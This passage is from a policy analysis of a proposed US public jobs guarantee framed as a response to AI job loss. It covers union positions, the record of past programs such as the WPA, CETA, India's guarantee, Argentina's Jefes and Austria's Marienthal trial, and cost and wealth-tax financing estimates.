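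The AFL-CIO also commissioned a survey. Its *New Polling* reports that more than nine in ten workers favor most of the protections tested, and that 94 percent think workers should know if their employer uses AI to monitor them. Only 7 percent of people with jobs said their employer had told them how or when it does so. The survey also found that workers trust unions more than either party to protect them from AI. Few people would object to being told about monitoring, so these results are less impressive than they look. The published results, like those of the Working Families Party's June poll, include nothing on public jobs.

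Unions took the same approach in Congress. In a spring 2026 letter, the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), the AFL-CIO and several large unions asked for minimum federal protections and for states to remain free to go further. The letter doesn't propose a jobs program. In November, the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a brief written with the AFL-CIO's technology institute, recommended stronger bargaining rights through bills like the PRO Act, which would make it easier to organize. According to Gruenberg's *Labor rolls out agenda for the new Congress* (2026), an expanded version of that bill is at the top of the AFL-CIO's agenda for 2027.

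This is a sensible priority for unions. A contract can limit layoffs before they happen, while a jobs program helps people after they lose their jobs, when many have left the union. But bargaining does little for graduates who haven't been hired. The strongest evidence of harm from AI concerns young workers, and unions represent only 5.6 percent of workers aged 16 to 24.

The Teamsters, a large union outside the AFL-CIO, have backed a different proposal, Senator Mark Kelly's bill to make AI companies pay into a fund for workers. Their president, Sean O'Brien, praised the bill in Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), saying it "focuses on the dignity of work". Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, endorsed it too. Kelly was not on the May list of the Guarantee's signers.

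State union federations in Maine, North Carolina and Texas have written their own platforms under the name "Contract with Working America". Organizers held long conversations with hundreds of thousands of people and turned the results into demands, according to Kuttner's *The New Union Way to Build Progressive Power* (2026). Kuttner finds the platforms similar in detail to other progressive platforms but thinks they have more legitimacy because they came from workers. Many working-class people ranked corruption above even the cost of living, which supports the Guarantee's promise to get big money out of politics more directly than it supports the jobs plank.

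### Public employees and subsidized workers

Public employee unions have good reason to fear that federally funded workers will replace their members. If a city pays its union groundskeepers $28 an hour and gets federal money to hire people at $18, it could save money by giving the groundskeepers' work to the new workers. The union would lose members and find it harder to negotiate a raise.

Congress can forbid a city to lay off groundskeepers and replace them with workers from a federal jobs program, but the city could still leave jobs empty when people retire, and it would be hard to prove that the program was the reason. Requiring equal pay works better because it removes most of the incentive to replace city workers with lower-paid ones, though the city would still save the whole wage if the federal government paid it. Federal training law goes further and requires a union's written consent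 to any activity that conflicts with its contract. A jobs program could copy that rule, but it would give unions a veto over some projects that unemployed people need.

Putting participants under the existing contract would make the union more likely to cooperate, because the union would gain members. But it would also raise costs and make a temporary program harder to run. Union contracts usually protect long-serving workers in a layoff, so participants would lose their jobs before the regular staff when federal money ran out. If the contract gave laid-off participants a right to be recalled, the city might have to offer them the next permanent openings, which would help them but leave fewer jobs for other applicants.

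### Construction unions and data centers

The building trades unions, which represent electricians, plumbers and other construction workers, have a more immediate conflict with the party. The party has recruited opponents of data centers to run for office, while some of these unions depend on data center construction for work. At one electricians' local in Columbus, Ohio, data centers provide 60 percent of the work, an apprentice told Labor Notes (*On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise*, 2026). Nationally, data centers are still a small share of union construction.

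Technology companies have encouraged this dependence. North America's Building Trades Unions, a federation of 14 trades, signed agreements in 2026 with Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm BlackRock that fund apprenticeships and increase union hiring. Meta's agreement is meant to send people directly from union training centers to its building sites, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta partners with trade unions to build AI data centers*. These agreements are already in place, while the party's program has no bill or budget.

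In *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, Mills Rodrigo (2026) finds that many unions see reasons to support the industry. Don Slaiman, an electricians' union officer near Washington, argues that if unions refuse the work, it will go to states where unions are weaker. That fear is reasonable for any one local, but less so when opposition to data centers is spreading. By December, five states had suspended approval of new data centers and 14 more were considering it.

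Other union leaders, from the flight attendants, the office workers and National Nurses United, have called for limits on data centers, mostly because they expect employers to use AI to monitor workers, automate jobs and break unions. Construction workers are divided. Members of nine locals complained to Labor Notes about working conditions, higher utility bills and the damage to their unions' reputation. The Ohio apprentice said there were almost no experienced electricians on site to train beginners. A jobs program that put many people into apprenticeships could face the same shortage.

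A compromise is possible because most of the construction jobs won't last. Axios' *Meta launches $115 million data center job guarantee* (2026) cites an estimate by a policy group Meta formed that data centers could create 4.7 million temporary jobs and 697,000 permanent ones. Electricians will need other projects when the building boom ends, and a jobs program could offer them work building housing and public works under project labor agreements. But a union officer whose members are building a data center today would want to see funding for those projects before supporting a pause.

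## What past public jobs programs achieved

Public jobs programs have usually succeeded at their simplest task, employing and paying people when private jobs are scarce. They have been less successful at moving people into regular jobs afterward, although one recent Austrian program did this well. In the United States in the 1970s, some cities used federal money for jobs they would have paid for anyway. Hardly any of the evidence covers office workers whose kind of work is disappearing.

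The table lists the programs that come up most often in the debate, with money in the prices of the time.

| Program | People employed | Pay | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works Progress Administration, US, 1935–43 | 8.5 million in all; over 3 million at the peak | $19 to $94 a month at the start | Roads, schools, hospitals, the arts | About $11 billion |
| CETA public service jobs, US, 1970s | About 750,000 at the peak | Up to $10,000 a year from federal funds | Local public services | About $12 billion in fiscal 1975–78 |
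| Subsidized jobs, US, 2009–10 | 260,000 to 280,000 | Varied; often low-wage | Private and public employers | $1.3 billion |
| Rural employment guarantee, India, from 2006 | Tens of millions of households a year | A minimum wage set for each state | Manual work in villages | Roughly $10 billion a year recently |
| Jefes, Argentina, from 2002 | About 2 million | 150 pesos a month | Community projects | About 1 percent of GDP |
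| Aktion 20,000, Austria, 2017–19 | 3,815 | Union scale | Health, social work, public offices | Up to €778 million budgeted, for 20,000 planned jobs |
| Marienthal trial, Austria, 2020–24 | 80 of 112 eligible people | About €1,500 a month | Gardening, carpentry, child care | €7.4 million budgeted |

### The Works Progress Administration

President Franklin Roosevelt created the Works Progress Administration (WPA) in 1935, when about one in five American workers was unemployed. Nearly a quarter of the country's families depended on WPA wages at some point, according to the agency's final report, Work Projects Administration (1946). The WPA employed an average of more than 3 million people in fiscal year 1939, or about a third of the unemployed. The same share of the unemployed in November 2026 would have been about 2.3 million people.

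The WPA is famous for construction, but it also employed tens of thousands of actors, musicians and writers, according to History.com's *Works Progress Administration (WPA)* (2017). An unemployed writer could research a state guidebook instead of digging ditches. These jobs are the best American precedent for matching public work to people with office skills.

The WPA was not a job guarantee. Applicants generally had to prove they were poor, each household could usually have only one WPA job, and Congress decided every year how many jobs to fund. The agency set monthly pay above cash relief but below what a full-time private job normally paid, so that workers would leave for private jobs when they could.

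The WPA's effect on its workers is much harder to measure than what they built. The economists Todd Neumann, Price Fishback and Shawn Kantor compared relief spending with private employment month by month in large cities during the 1930s. After spending on work relief rose, private employment fell and private earnings rose. This supports employers' complaints at the time that relief jobs made it harder to hire. World War II ended mass unemployment before anyone could learn how WPA workers would have done in an ordinary job market.

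The long-term evidence is better for a smaller program, the Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young men to plant trees and build parks. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) cites research by Aizer and colleagues, who found that taking part raised lifetime earnings by 4.6 percent and added about a year of life. The men lived in camps that fed them well, so the meals may have improved their health as much as the work did. The same researchers found similar results in a 1990s randomized trial of Job Corps, a modern counterpart, but Job Corps mostly provides training.

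### Public service jobs in the 1970s

The Comprehensive Employment and Training Act of 1973 (CETA) gave federal money to states and local governments to train people and to hire the unemployed for public service jobs. The federal government paid up to $10,000 a year per worker, more than $50,000 in today's money. These were the largest federal employment and training programs of their time, according to *Moving Participants From Public Service Employment Programs into Unsubsidized Jobs* (1979), a report by GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress. But even at their peak in 1978, they employed only about one unemployed person in eight, a much smaller share than the WPA had.

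Critics still cite CETA as the reason not to try again, and some of the complaints were justified. GAO found in an earlier report that local governments did not always use the money to create new jobs, that some participants were ineligible, and that relatively few moved into permanent, unsubsidized jobs. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Comprehensive Employment and Training Act* describes allegations of fraud and waste as spending grew. The Labor Department spent $34 billion on jobs and training during Jimmy Carter's presidency, and local officials made most of the hiring decisions.

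The most damaging charge was substitution, meaning that cities used federal grants to pay for jobs they would have funded anyway. But it is hard to know which jobs a city would have funded without the grant. Several big cities were close to bankruptcy in the mid-1970s and were laying off regular staff. If a city used federal money to keep a street sweeper, that might look like substitution, even though the city would otherwise have laid the sweeper off.

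Some economists using statistics on local budgets and payrolls estimated that cities eventually substituted federal money for their own in nearly every job, while others found little substitution. Cook, Adams and Rawlins drew on more direct evidence from researchers in 40 local areas, most of them academics who lived there. In four rounds between 1977 and 1980, these researchers went through program and budget records and interviewed officials. They put substitution at roughly a fifth of the jobs or less, and judged that the program had worked well from 1976 to 1978. This is probably the most reliable estimate because the researchers could ask about particular jobs, although officials had good reason to tell them that the jobs were new.

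In 1978 Congress responded to the criticism by lowering pay, limiting how long people could stay and reserving more jobs for the most disadvantaged. These rules made cities less likely to replace regular staff with program workers, since a city can't easily replace an experienced bookkeeper with someone who has few skills and must leave within 18 months. They also made the workers less useful to the city. A program that hires laid-off office workers would give cities more reason to replace regular staff, because many of the new hires could do a city's regular work from the first day.

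In his 1978 *Remarks on Signing Into Law the Full Employment and Comprehensive Employment* (The American Presidency Project), President Carter exaggerated the effect of his economic program, which included the Comprehensive Employment and Training Act (CETA). He credited the program with a 25 percent fall in unemployment and more than 6.5 million new jobs. At most about 750,000 people held CETA public service jobs at one time, so the recovery from the 1974–75 recession must have produced most of the gain.

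Supporters of public jobs argue that CETA's reputation is worse than its record. In *Shattering the Myth of Failure*, Johnson and Lopez (1997) blame that reputation on media reports of alleged fraud and abuse, and point to ten other public jobs programs with more promising results. President Ronald Reagan's administration ended CETA's public service jobs. The National Jobs for All Coalition's *Comprehensive Employment and Training Act (CETA)* notes that Congress replaced CETA itself in 1982, when unemployment was nearly 10 percent.

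One part of CETA came closer to a job guarantee than anything else the federal government has tried. GAO's *CETA Demonstration Provides Lessons on Implementing Youth Programs* (1980) describes a trial that guaranteed jobs to disadvantaged teenagers if they stayed in school or went back. About 76,000 took part in 17 areas, working part-time during the school year and full-time in summer, usually for the minimum wage. The evaluators found that the trial greatly increased the teenagers' employment while it lasted but did not keep more of them in school.

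### Why Congress never created a right to a job

President Roosevelt put the right to a useful and adequately paid job first in his 1944 "second Bill of Rights." The Full Employment Bill of 1945 came close to putting that right into law, but Congress instead passed the weaker Employment Act of 1946. The act made the federal government responsible for conditions in which people who wanted work could find it, but did not require the government to hire anyone if it failed.

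Senator Hubert Humphrey complained in 1976 that presidents had "conveniently ignored" the Employment Act of 1946. Federal Reserve History's *Full Employment and Balanced Growth Act of 1978 (Humphrey-Hawkins)* explains that Humphrey wanted Congress to set specific employment goals and the government to provide jobs if the economy missed them. Representative Augustus Hawkins, the House sponsor, had proposed a stronger bill in 1974 that would have let people sue for a job. Supporters dropped that provision as they looked for votes.

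Inflation was the main other reason the proposal was weakened. Opponents argued that if the government hired everyone at good wages, private employers would have to raise pay and then prices. This was a strong argument in 1978, when inflation was high and rising. *Humphrey-Hawkins Update* (Williams, 1978) reports that the House passed its final version 257 to 152 that March, after adding an amendment related to inflation. The law enacted in October was much less interventionist than the early drafts, according to Federal Reserve History's *Employment Act of 1946* (2016).

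The Humphrey-Hawkins Act set a target of 4 percent unemployment by 1983. It allowed for public jobs as a last resort, but only after a delay and at low pay, and it did not fund any. Unemployment averaged 9.6 percent in 1983, and the act gave nobody the right to sue over the missed target. Its most lasting effect was that the Federal Reserve had to start reporting regularly to Congress on its plans.

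Interest in the idea faded for decades but did not disappear. The National Jobs for All Coalition's *The Humphrey Hawkins Full Employment and Balanced Growth Act (1978)* reprints a 2008 article by Helen Lachs Ginsburg that connects this history to a job guarantee proposed by the economist William Darity. Darity published a fuller plan with Mark Paul and Darrick Hamilton in 2018, and Senator Cory Booker introduced the first version of the pilot bill that year. Senator Bernie Sanders ran for president on a job guarantee in 2020.

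### Subsidized jobs after the financial crisis

Congress returned to subsidized jobs on a small scale in the 2009 Recovery Act, which created a $5 billion emergency fund for state welfare programs. States spent $1.3 billion of it on subsidized jobs for an estimated 280,000 people, according to the Congressional Research Service (2014). The cost, about $4,600 a person, was low partly because the jobs were short and low-paid, and because employers often paid some of the wages. About half of the placements were summer jobs for young people.

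States set the program up quickly. MDRC, a research organization that reviewed it, found that 15 states placed more than 5,000 people each, although many had less than a year to prepare. Most of the adult jobs ended when the fund expired in September 2010, with unemployment still above 9 percent.

The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities reports that two-thirds of the employers interviewed for an evaluation said they had created new positions for the subsidized workers. These employers had just received free or cheap labor, so they might be expected to say this. The average annual earnings of the long-term unemployed rose by about $7,000 after the program in Mississippi and Florida and by about $4,000 in Los Angeles and Wisconsin. Some of that gain would have happened anyway, because the economy was recovering and people who start with almost no earnings can hardly earn less. In all four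 places, earnings rose much more for the long-term unemployed than for people who had been out of work for a shorter time, which is more informative than the gain alone.

### India and Argentina

India has run the largest job guarantee in the world. A 2005 law entitled every rural household to 100 days of paid manual work a year, such as digging ponds or building village roads. The average household in the program got about half that. Many workers waited weeks for their pay or lost some of it to corrupt officials.

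Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, in *General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs*, studied a reform that used electronic cards to pay workers more reliably in a public jobs program in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. The state introduced the cards first in areas the researchers had chosen at random. Earnings rose by 14 percent among households the program served, and poverty fell by 26 percent. Only 14 percent of the extra income came from the program. The rest came mainly from private employers, who paid more and hired more.

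Employment can rise with wages when one landowner provides most of the jobs in a village, even though employers normally hire fewer people when wages go up. Such a landowner can keep wages low and will do without some workers to avoid having to pay everyone more. A public job gives workers an alternative, so the landowner has to offer a better wage anyway and no longer gains by hiring less. The results fit this explanation, because employment grew more in villages where a few people owned most of the land. Landowners' returns also fell.

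The study measures the benefit of running a job guarantee well rather than the benefit of having one. Other researchers have reached less favorable conclusions about India's program as a whole. A paper on Austria by Ahammer, Halla and colleagues cites the study as evidence that the program crowds out private employment, but private employment rose in Andhra Pradesh. The paper also cites an earlier study by Imbert and Papp, which did find that public jobs replaced some private work.

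In December 2025 India's parliament replaced the 2005 law. The new law promises 125 days of work a year but makes most states pay 40 percent of the cost. Under the old law, the central government paid all of the wages for unskilled work. The new law also lets states suspend the program for up to 60 days in the busy farming seasons, because farmers had long complained that the guarantee made it hard to hire at harvest time. The central government can now fix each state's budget in advance. A state that runs out of money will have to pay for any further jobs itself or turn people away, so the longer guarantee may be worth less to workers than the old one.

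Argentina built its program much faster, during an economic collapse that pushed unemployment above 20 percent. The 2002 *Jefes* plan, named for the heads of household it was meant to help, paid unemployed parents 150 pesos a month (about $45) for at least 20 hours a week of community work or training. Roughly 2 million people joined within about a year.

Emanuela Galasso and Martin Ravallion of the World Bank compared participants with similar people who had applied but weren't yet receiving the payment. They found that the program reduced unemployment and extreme poverty, though many participants did not meet the official rules. About half of the participants, many of them women, would otherwise have been out of the labor force rather than unemployed. An American program could also draw people from outside the labor force, because 5.5 million people wanted a job in November 2026 but weren't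 counted as unemployed.

The Argentine government began moving people from Jefes to other benefits after a few years, as the economy recovered. Jefes was an emergency program with very low pay, so it is better evidence that a government can employ 2 million people quickly than that it can give them good jobs.

### The Marienthal trial

Austria has tested the idea most carefully, in Marienthal, a town whose textile factory closed during the Great Depression. A famous 1933 study by Marie Jahoda and colleagues described how the townspeople lost their sense of time and purpose along with their wages. In October 2020 the regional employment service began offering a job to everyone in the surrounding municipality who had been out of work for at least nine months.

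Participants first had about eight weeks of training and counseling. Some then found regular jobs, with or without a wage subsidy, but most of those who took jobs worked for a new social enterprise that renovated furniture, looked after gardens and helped older residents. Everyone earned at least the minimum in the union agreement for their occupation. Nobody turned down a job offer, although people could refuse and keep their unemployment benefits.

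Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, made three comparisons:

- They sorted the first 62 participants into pairs of similar people and chose one of each pair at random to start four months early.
- They built a "synthetic" town, a weighted average of similar towns that had followed the same path before 2020, and compared its unemployment rate with the real one.
- They compared participants with long-term unemployed people in three of those towns.

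The first comparison is the fairest, but it covers only the few months before the second group started work. The early group had been employed for 53 percent of the days since the program began, and the later group for 6 percent. The early group also had higher incomes, felt more secure and more recognized, and were more active. The researchers found no clear change in physical health, anxiety or depression. The samples are tiny, and the income comparison included only 38 people.

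The researchers could follow people for longer in the comparison with other towns. Over three and a half years, participants worked an average of 771 days, while the comparison group averaged 216. Most of the difference came from the program's own jobs, but participants also spent 29 more days in unsubsidized work.

Long-term unemployment in the area fell by about 1.5 percentage points, more than in any of the 25 towns the researchers used as a check. Total unemployment fell by about 1 point relative to the synthetic town, but this effect is less certain because roughly three in ten of the other towns did at least as well by the same measure without any program.

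The researchers also found no sign that program jobs displaced regular ones. If every program job had displaced a regular one, short-term unemployment in the town would have risen by half, and they would probably have noticed. They could easily have missed a smaller effect. Unemployed people did not seem to stop looking for work so that they could qualify for the program. In their first nine months of unemployment, they found jobs faster than people in the synthetic town.

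Cost estimates have become less favorable. The 2025 draft concluded that participants' higher incomes fully matched the extra spending. In the version accepted by an economics journal, *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2026), the program cost €237 a month per participant and raised income by €102. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how much one values the gains in well-being.

A similar program in the United States would cost far more than €237. The Austrian program budgeted €29,841 per participant a year, or about €2,500 a month, according to Lehner (2023). Its net cost was much lower largely because Austria pays benefits to the long-term unemployed indefinitely and saved that money when they went to work. Most American states stop paying after 26 weeks, so a program there would save little.

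Lehner and Kasy (2025) report in *Universal Job Guarantee Boosts Wellbeing, Eliminates Long-Term Unemployment* that Austria's finance minister announced €50 million for a wider rollout of the job guarantee. They helped design the trial with the employment service, so they were not independent of it, but they published their plans for the first two comparisons before the trial began.

### Moving people into regular jobs

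Most economists have judged public jobs by whether participants later find regular work, and by that standard the results are usually poor. *Active Labour Market Policy Evaluations* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2010) combined 199 estimates from 97 studies of programs for the unemployed. Help with job search had fairly good results, training tended to help after a year or two, and public sector jobs were less effective than either. Their later review, *What Works?*, covered more than 200 studies and found larger gains from programs that build skills, among the long-term unemployed, and during recessions.

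Public jobs may do badly at helping people find other work because they leave too little time to look for it, or because employers don't value the experience. The type of work seems to matter. A Swedish study by Mörk, Ottosson and Vikman found that people placed in ordinary workplaces in Stockholm were more likely to have jobs later, while people in specially created outdoor jobs, such as picking up litter, tended to go back to unemployment.

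A bigger Austrian program did much better than the reviews would predict. In 2017 the government began Aktion 20,000, which paid the full wages of long-term unemployed people aged 50 and over for up to two years, mostly in public offices and nonprofits. A new right-wing government stopped it after six months, but people who had already applied could finish. *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (Ahammer, Halla and colleagues, 2025) estimates that four years after they started, participants were 43 percentage points more likely to have a regular, unsubsidized job.

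The 43-point estimate is extraordinarily large but imprecise. The researchers compared people just above the program's minimum age with people just below it. Because the program ended so soon, being old enough made people only about 7.5 percentage points more likely to take part. It made them about 3 points more likely to have a job four years later. The estimate comes from dividing the second number by the first, so a small error in the second becomes a large error in the result. The true effect could plausibly be as low as 15 points, which would still be very good for people in their fifties who had been out of work for a year.

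A year after leaving the program, about half of the participants with regular jobs were still with the employer that had taken them on through it. This suggests that two years of free labor gave employers time to learn that people they would never have interviewed were good at the job. A shorter program would apparently have worked as well, since the researchers found no further benefit after about 16 months. Over four years, the government got back about 68 percent of what it spent.

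Supporters of a job guarantee also reply to the reviews that moving people into private jobs is not its main purpose. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), a brief by Kasy and Lehner, argues for counting social inclusion and dignity as results, along with income. On this view, a 58-year-old who repairs furniture for three years and then retires does not count as a failure.

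The work itself also has value. When demand is weak, an unemployed carpenter who builds a bike path gives the town something it would not otherwise have had, even if the carpenter is no more employable afterward. This argument is convincing in a deep slump if the work is useful, but it is weaker when employers are short of staff, because the carpenter might otherwise have been building something else.

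### How far this evidence applies to AI job loss

Most of these programs were for people who had lost work in a slump, or for the rural poor, and their sponsors expected private jobs to come back. In late 2026, by contrast, American unemployment was 4 percent, and AI had mainly hurt beginners in office jobs. The later review by Card and colleagues gives some reason to expect smaller benefits outside a recession. If AI did cause mass unemployment, the WPA and Jefes would become much more relevant.

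Austria's Aktion 20,000 was too small for the findings about displacement to apply reliably to a program of a million jobs. In the regions where it began, participants made up an average of 0.68 percent of the unemployed, so it could hardly have affected anyone else's chances of finding work, whatever its design.

Aktion 20,000's two years of guaranteed work did not seem to help white-collar workers much in the end. They were more likely to have a job only during the first months, and the program's lasting gains came from blue-collar workers. The sample of white-collar workers was small, all of them were about 50 or older, and AI had nothing to do with their unemployment. But they resemble the laid-off claims processor more than any other group that researchers have studied.

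A more hopeful finding from the same study, for people whose old jobs are gone, is that 96 percent of the participants who found regular work did so in a different industry from their last regular job. A temporary public job may therefore help people move to an industry they would not have entered on their own. However, the records show industries, not occupations, so a bookkeeper who moved from a hotel to a hospital would count as having changed industry but would be just as exposed to AI as before.

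The American evidence on young people is mostly about poor teenagers and men with little schooling. A college graduate who can't get a first office job has different problems, and might not gain 4.6 percent in lifetime earnings from planting trees. Governments in the Gulf states long provided citizens with secure, well-paid and fairly easy jobs, and *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* reports that many young people there chose to stay unemployed until one opened up. An American program with a limited number of attractive permanent jobs could lead graduates to do the same.

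The gains in well-being probably depend less on why someone lost their job. A person replaced by software can miss the routine and company of work as much as one whose factory closed. But people in the Marienthal trial had been unemployed for an average of more than four of the previous ten years. A graduate waiting tables already has a routine and colleagues, so a public job would improve their well-being less.

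## What the program would cost and who would pay

The Working Families Party has not said how much its national jobs program would cost. If the program paid $25 an hour, it would cost roughly $100 billion a year for 1.5 million jobs and $660 billion for 10 million. A wealth tax like Senator Elizabeth Warren's could pay for the smaller program several times over, but its sponsors want to spend the money on other things. Representative Greg Casar designed a tax on AI companies specifically to pay for jobs, but at the industry's mid-2026 sales it would raise only about $5 billion a year.

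### From wages to net cost

The net cost of a jobs program is the number of people in it times the cost of each job, minus what the government saves on other benefits and collects in extra taxes. A full-time worker works 2,080 hours a year, so each job costs $52,000 a year in wages at the $25 an hour in Representative Ayanna Pressley's resolution.

The other costs require assumptions. Employers pay 7.65 percent of wages in Social Security and Medicare taxes, or about $4,000 here. In 2025 the average employer spent about $8,000 on health insurance for a single worker and $20,000 for a family, so the table includes $12,000 for health coverage and retirement together. It also adds a quarter of wages for materials, supervision and office costs, which is probably too little for a crew repairing a bridge and more than enough for a library assistant.

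The government would recover some of the money through taxes and lower spending on benefits. The program's payroll taxes only move from one federal account to another, and a single worker with no other income would pay about $4,000 in payroll tax and another $4,000 in income tax. The savings on benefits are harder to estimate. They could exceed $10,000 for someone who would otherwise collect unemployment insurance for six months, but would be zero for a graduate who lives with parents and collects no benefits. The table assumes savings of $3,000 per worker.

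| | Per job | 1.5 million jobs | 10 million jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | $52,000 | $78 billion | $520 billion |
| Employer payroll taxes | $4,000 | $6 billion | $40 billion |
| Health coverage and retirement | $12,000 | $18 billion | $120 billion |
| Materials, supervision, offices | $13,000 | $19.5 billion | $130 billion |
| **Gross cost** | **$81,000** | **$121.5 billion** | **$810 billion** |
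| Taxes that come back | −$12,000 | −$18 billion | −$120 billion |
| Savings on other benefits | −$3,000 | −$4.5 billion | −$30 billion |
| **Net cost** | **$66,000** | **$99 billion** | **$660 billion** |

The larger program would cost about 12 percent of the $5.6 trillion that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects federal taxes to raise in 2026. Each additional job would cost more if some of the program's jobs replaced ones that cities would have paid for anyway. If a fifth did, which is near the top of the range in the most reliable estimate for the 1970s, the net cost per additional job would rise from $66,000 to $82,500.

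Economists published two detailed plans in 2018 with similar total costs. Mark Paul, William Darity and Darrick Hamilton estimated that a job guarantee would cost $543 billion a year for about 9.7 million full-time jobs, or roughly $56,000 a job including benefits and materials. Prices have risen by about a third since then, so the same program would now cost around $720 billion. But its pay started at only $11.83 an hour, or about $16 in today's money.

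A team at the Levy Economics Institute, a research center at Bard College, proposed paying $15 an hour and expected as many as 15 million people to join. They put the net cost at roughly 1 to 1.5 percent of GDP, or $300 billion to $460 billion in today's economy. That is low for so many people, partly because their model counted tax revenue from the private growth that participants' spending would generate. Counting that revenue is reasonable in a slump, but it was more optimistic in 2018, when unemployment was about 4 percent, as it is now.

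### How many people would join

Enrollment is the most uncertain number because it depends on how much the program pays. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 6.9 million people as unemployed and another 5.5 million who want a job but are not counted as unemployed, for a total of 12.4 million. If the program attracted only people from these two groups, an enrollment of 10 million would be close to the maximum.

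But people who already have jobs could join too. The typical American wage is close to $25 an hour, so about half of the country's 147 million employees earn less than that. If one in ten of them switched, the program would gain more than 7 million people, more than the total number of unemployed. The gross cost of their jobs alone would be about $600 billion. One in ten may be too low, or it may be too high, since employers would raise pay to keep some workers and many people like their jobs or don't trust a new government program to last.

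The 2018 estimates are little help because they assumed lower pay relative to typical wages. The Levy team's $15 was about 80 percent of the typical wage at the time, and Paul, Darity and Hamilton's minimum was less than two-thirds of that wage. At $25 today, far more people would get a raise by joining than under either proposal. Lowering the program's pay to $20 would cut costs both by reducing each person's wages and by drawing fewer people from other jobs.

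AI makes the program's cost even harder to predict. Each additional percentage point of unemployment means about 1.7 million more people out of work, and hiring all of them would cost about $110 billion a year after savings. Congress could make the cost predictable by capping the budget, as Casar's bill does by spending only what its tax raises, but then some people who needed a job wouldn't get one.

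### Inflation and private employers

A large program could raise prices in two ways. Participants would spend most of their new wages, and private employers would have to pay more to keep staff, then charge customers more. The Levy team estimated that its program would add less than one percentage point to inflation at the peak. Several team members subscribe to modern monetary theory, which holds that a government that issues its own currency doesn't need taxes to cover its spending, and that the real limit on spending is inflation. Most economists reject much of that theory but would agree that inflation matters here.

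The program could push up prices even if taxes on the rich fully funded it. A billionaire who pays an extra $1 million in tax will hardly spend less, while 20 people who get $50,000 jobs will spend a lot more. The risk depends mostly on the program's size. At 1.5 million jobs, the net cost is about 0.3 percent of GDP, too little to have much effect on inflation. At 10 million, it is more than 2 percent, and with unemployment at 4 percent, much of that spending would probably go into higher prices.

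Supporters reply that a job guarantee shrinks when private employers are hiring, which takes money out of the economy when inflation is a risk. That works if most private jobs pay better than the program, but at $25 an hour, many people would have no reason to leave. The inflation objection is weakest if AI puts millions of people out of work, as the party says it fears, because they would spend less and employers would have plenty of applicants without raising pay.

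When workers leave private firms for public jobs, the firms lose their labor, even if prices don't rise. A cashier who leaves a $16-an-hour job for a $25 public one is better off, but the store loses a cashier. The country gains if the cashier now looks after someone who would otherwise go without care, but loses if the cashier works on a project that a town invented to use up its grant.

The best evidence that a public jobs program need not reduce private employment comes from a study in Andhra Pradesh, where a better-run program raised both private wages and private employment. The same could happen in parts of the United States where employers have enough power to hold down wages. But $25 an hour is more than three times the federal minimum wage, and most workers in a state like Mississippi earn less than that. A small wage increase there might draw more people into private work, but one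 this large would probably close some businesses.

Higher wages would also make the party's other promises more expensive. The Guarantee promises low-cost childcare, so if private centers raised their fees to pay those wages, the government would presumably have to cover the difference.

### Warren's wealth tax

Warren and Representative Pramila Jayapal, both endorsers, sponsor the wealth tax that The New Republic likened to the Guarantee's "Tax the rich". Each year, households would pay 2 percent of their net worth between $50 million and $1 billion, and 3 percent of anything above that. A household worth $60 million would pay $200,000, and one worth $2 billion would pay $49 million.

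The Berkeley economists Saez and Zucman (2026), who have worked on the idea with Warren for years, estimate that the tax would apply to about 260,000 families and raise $514 billion in the first year and $6.17 trillion over ten years. The first year's revenue could pay for 7.8 million jobs at $66,000 each.

Estimates of how much Warren's wealth tax would raise have changed considerably. Her 2020 presidential campaign version had a higher top rate but was estimated to raise only $3.75 trillion, and the 2021 version $3 trillion, according to The American Prospect's *Billionaire Wealth Has Doubled So Far This Decade* (2026). CBS News' *As wealth taxes gain traction, Warren proposes levy on the ultra-rich* attributes the latest increase to the growing fortunes of the richest families. Those fortunes are largely in company shares, so a fall in the stock market would quickly reduce the revenue.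 A jobs program would need the money most in a recession, when share prices are often low.

Critics mostly attack Saez and Zucman's assumption that avoidance would cut rich households' tax bills by 15 percent. They got the figure by averaging studies of four countries. A 1 percent wealth tax reduced the wealth people reported by less than 1 percent in Sweden and Denmark, 2 to 3 percent in Colombia, and 23 to 34 percent in Switzerland. Saez and Zucman call the Swiss result an outlier, with some justification, because it extrapolates from very small differences in tax rates. But it accounts for nearly all of their 15 percent. Without the Swiss study, the estimate would be about 2 percent. Using only that study would raise it to 57 percent and cut first-year revenue to about $260 billion.

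*Blood from a Stone* (2026), by the S Corporation Association, a lobby for privately held businesses, dismisses the whole estimate as fantasy. A dispute over a different wealth tax gives a better sense of the disagreement. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna want to tax billionaires' wealth at 5 percent a year, which they say would raise $4.4 trillion over a decade. Bloomberg Government's *Progressives Float Annual Wealth Tax on Billionaires* (2026) reports that some analysts consider that far too high. The conservative Tax Foundation's estimate is about $3.3 trillion, a quarter less, according to Common Dreams' *How to Tax the Rich*. The same reduction would leave Warren's tax raising about $385 billion in its first year, still nearly four times the cost of the smaller jobs program.

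Other countries' experience is less encouraging. Twelve rich countries taxed net wealth in 1990, and only four still did in 2017. Garrett Watson of the Tax Foundation cites foreign experience as a reason to expect less revenue than sponsors advertise. However, many of the European taxes exempted important assets and applied to people who were only moderately rich, and the very rich could escape some of them by moving to a neighboring country. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, and the *Ultra-Millionaire Tax Act of 2026* (Warren, Jayapal and Boyle, 2026) would add a 40 percent tax on the wealth above $50 million of people who give up their citizenship. It would also require audits of at least 30 percent of those subject to the wealth tax each year and give the tax agency $100 billion. The hardest problem would still be valuing private companies every year when nobody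 has offered to buy them.

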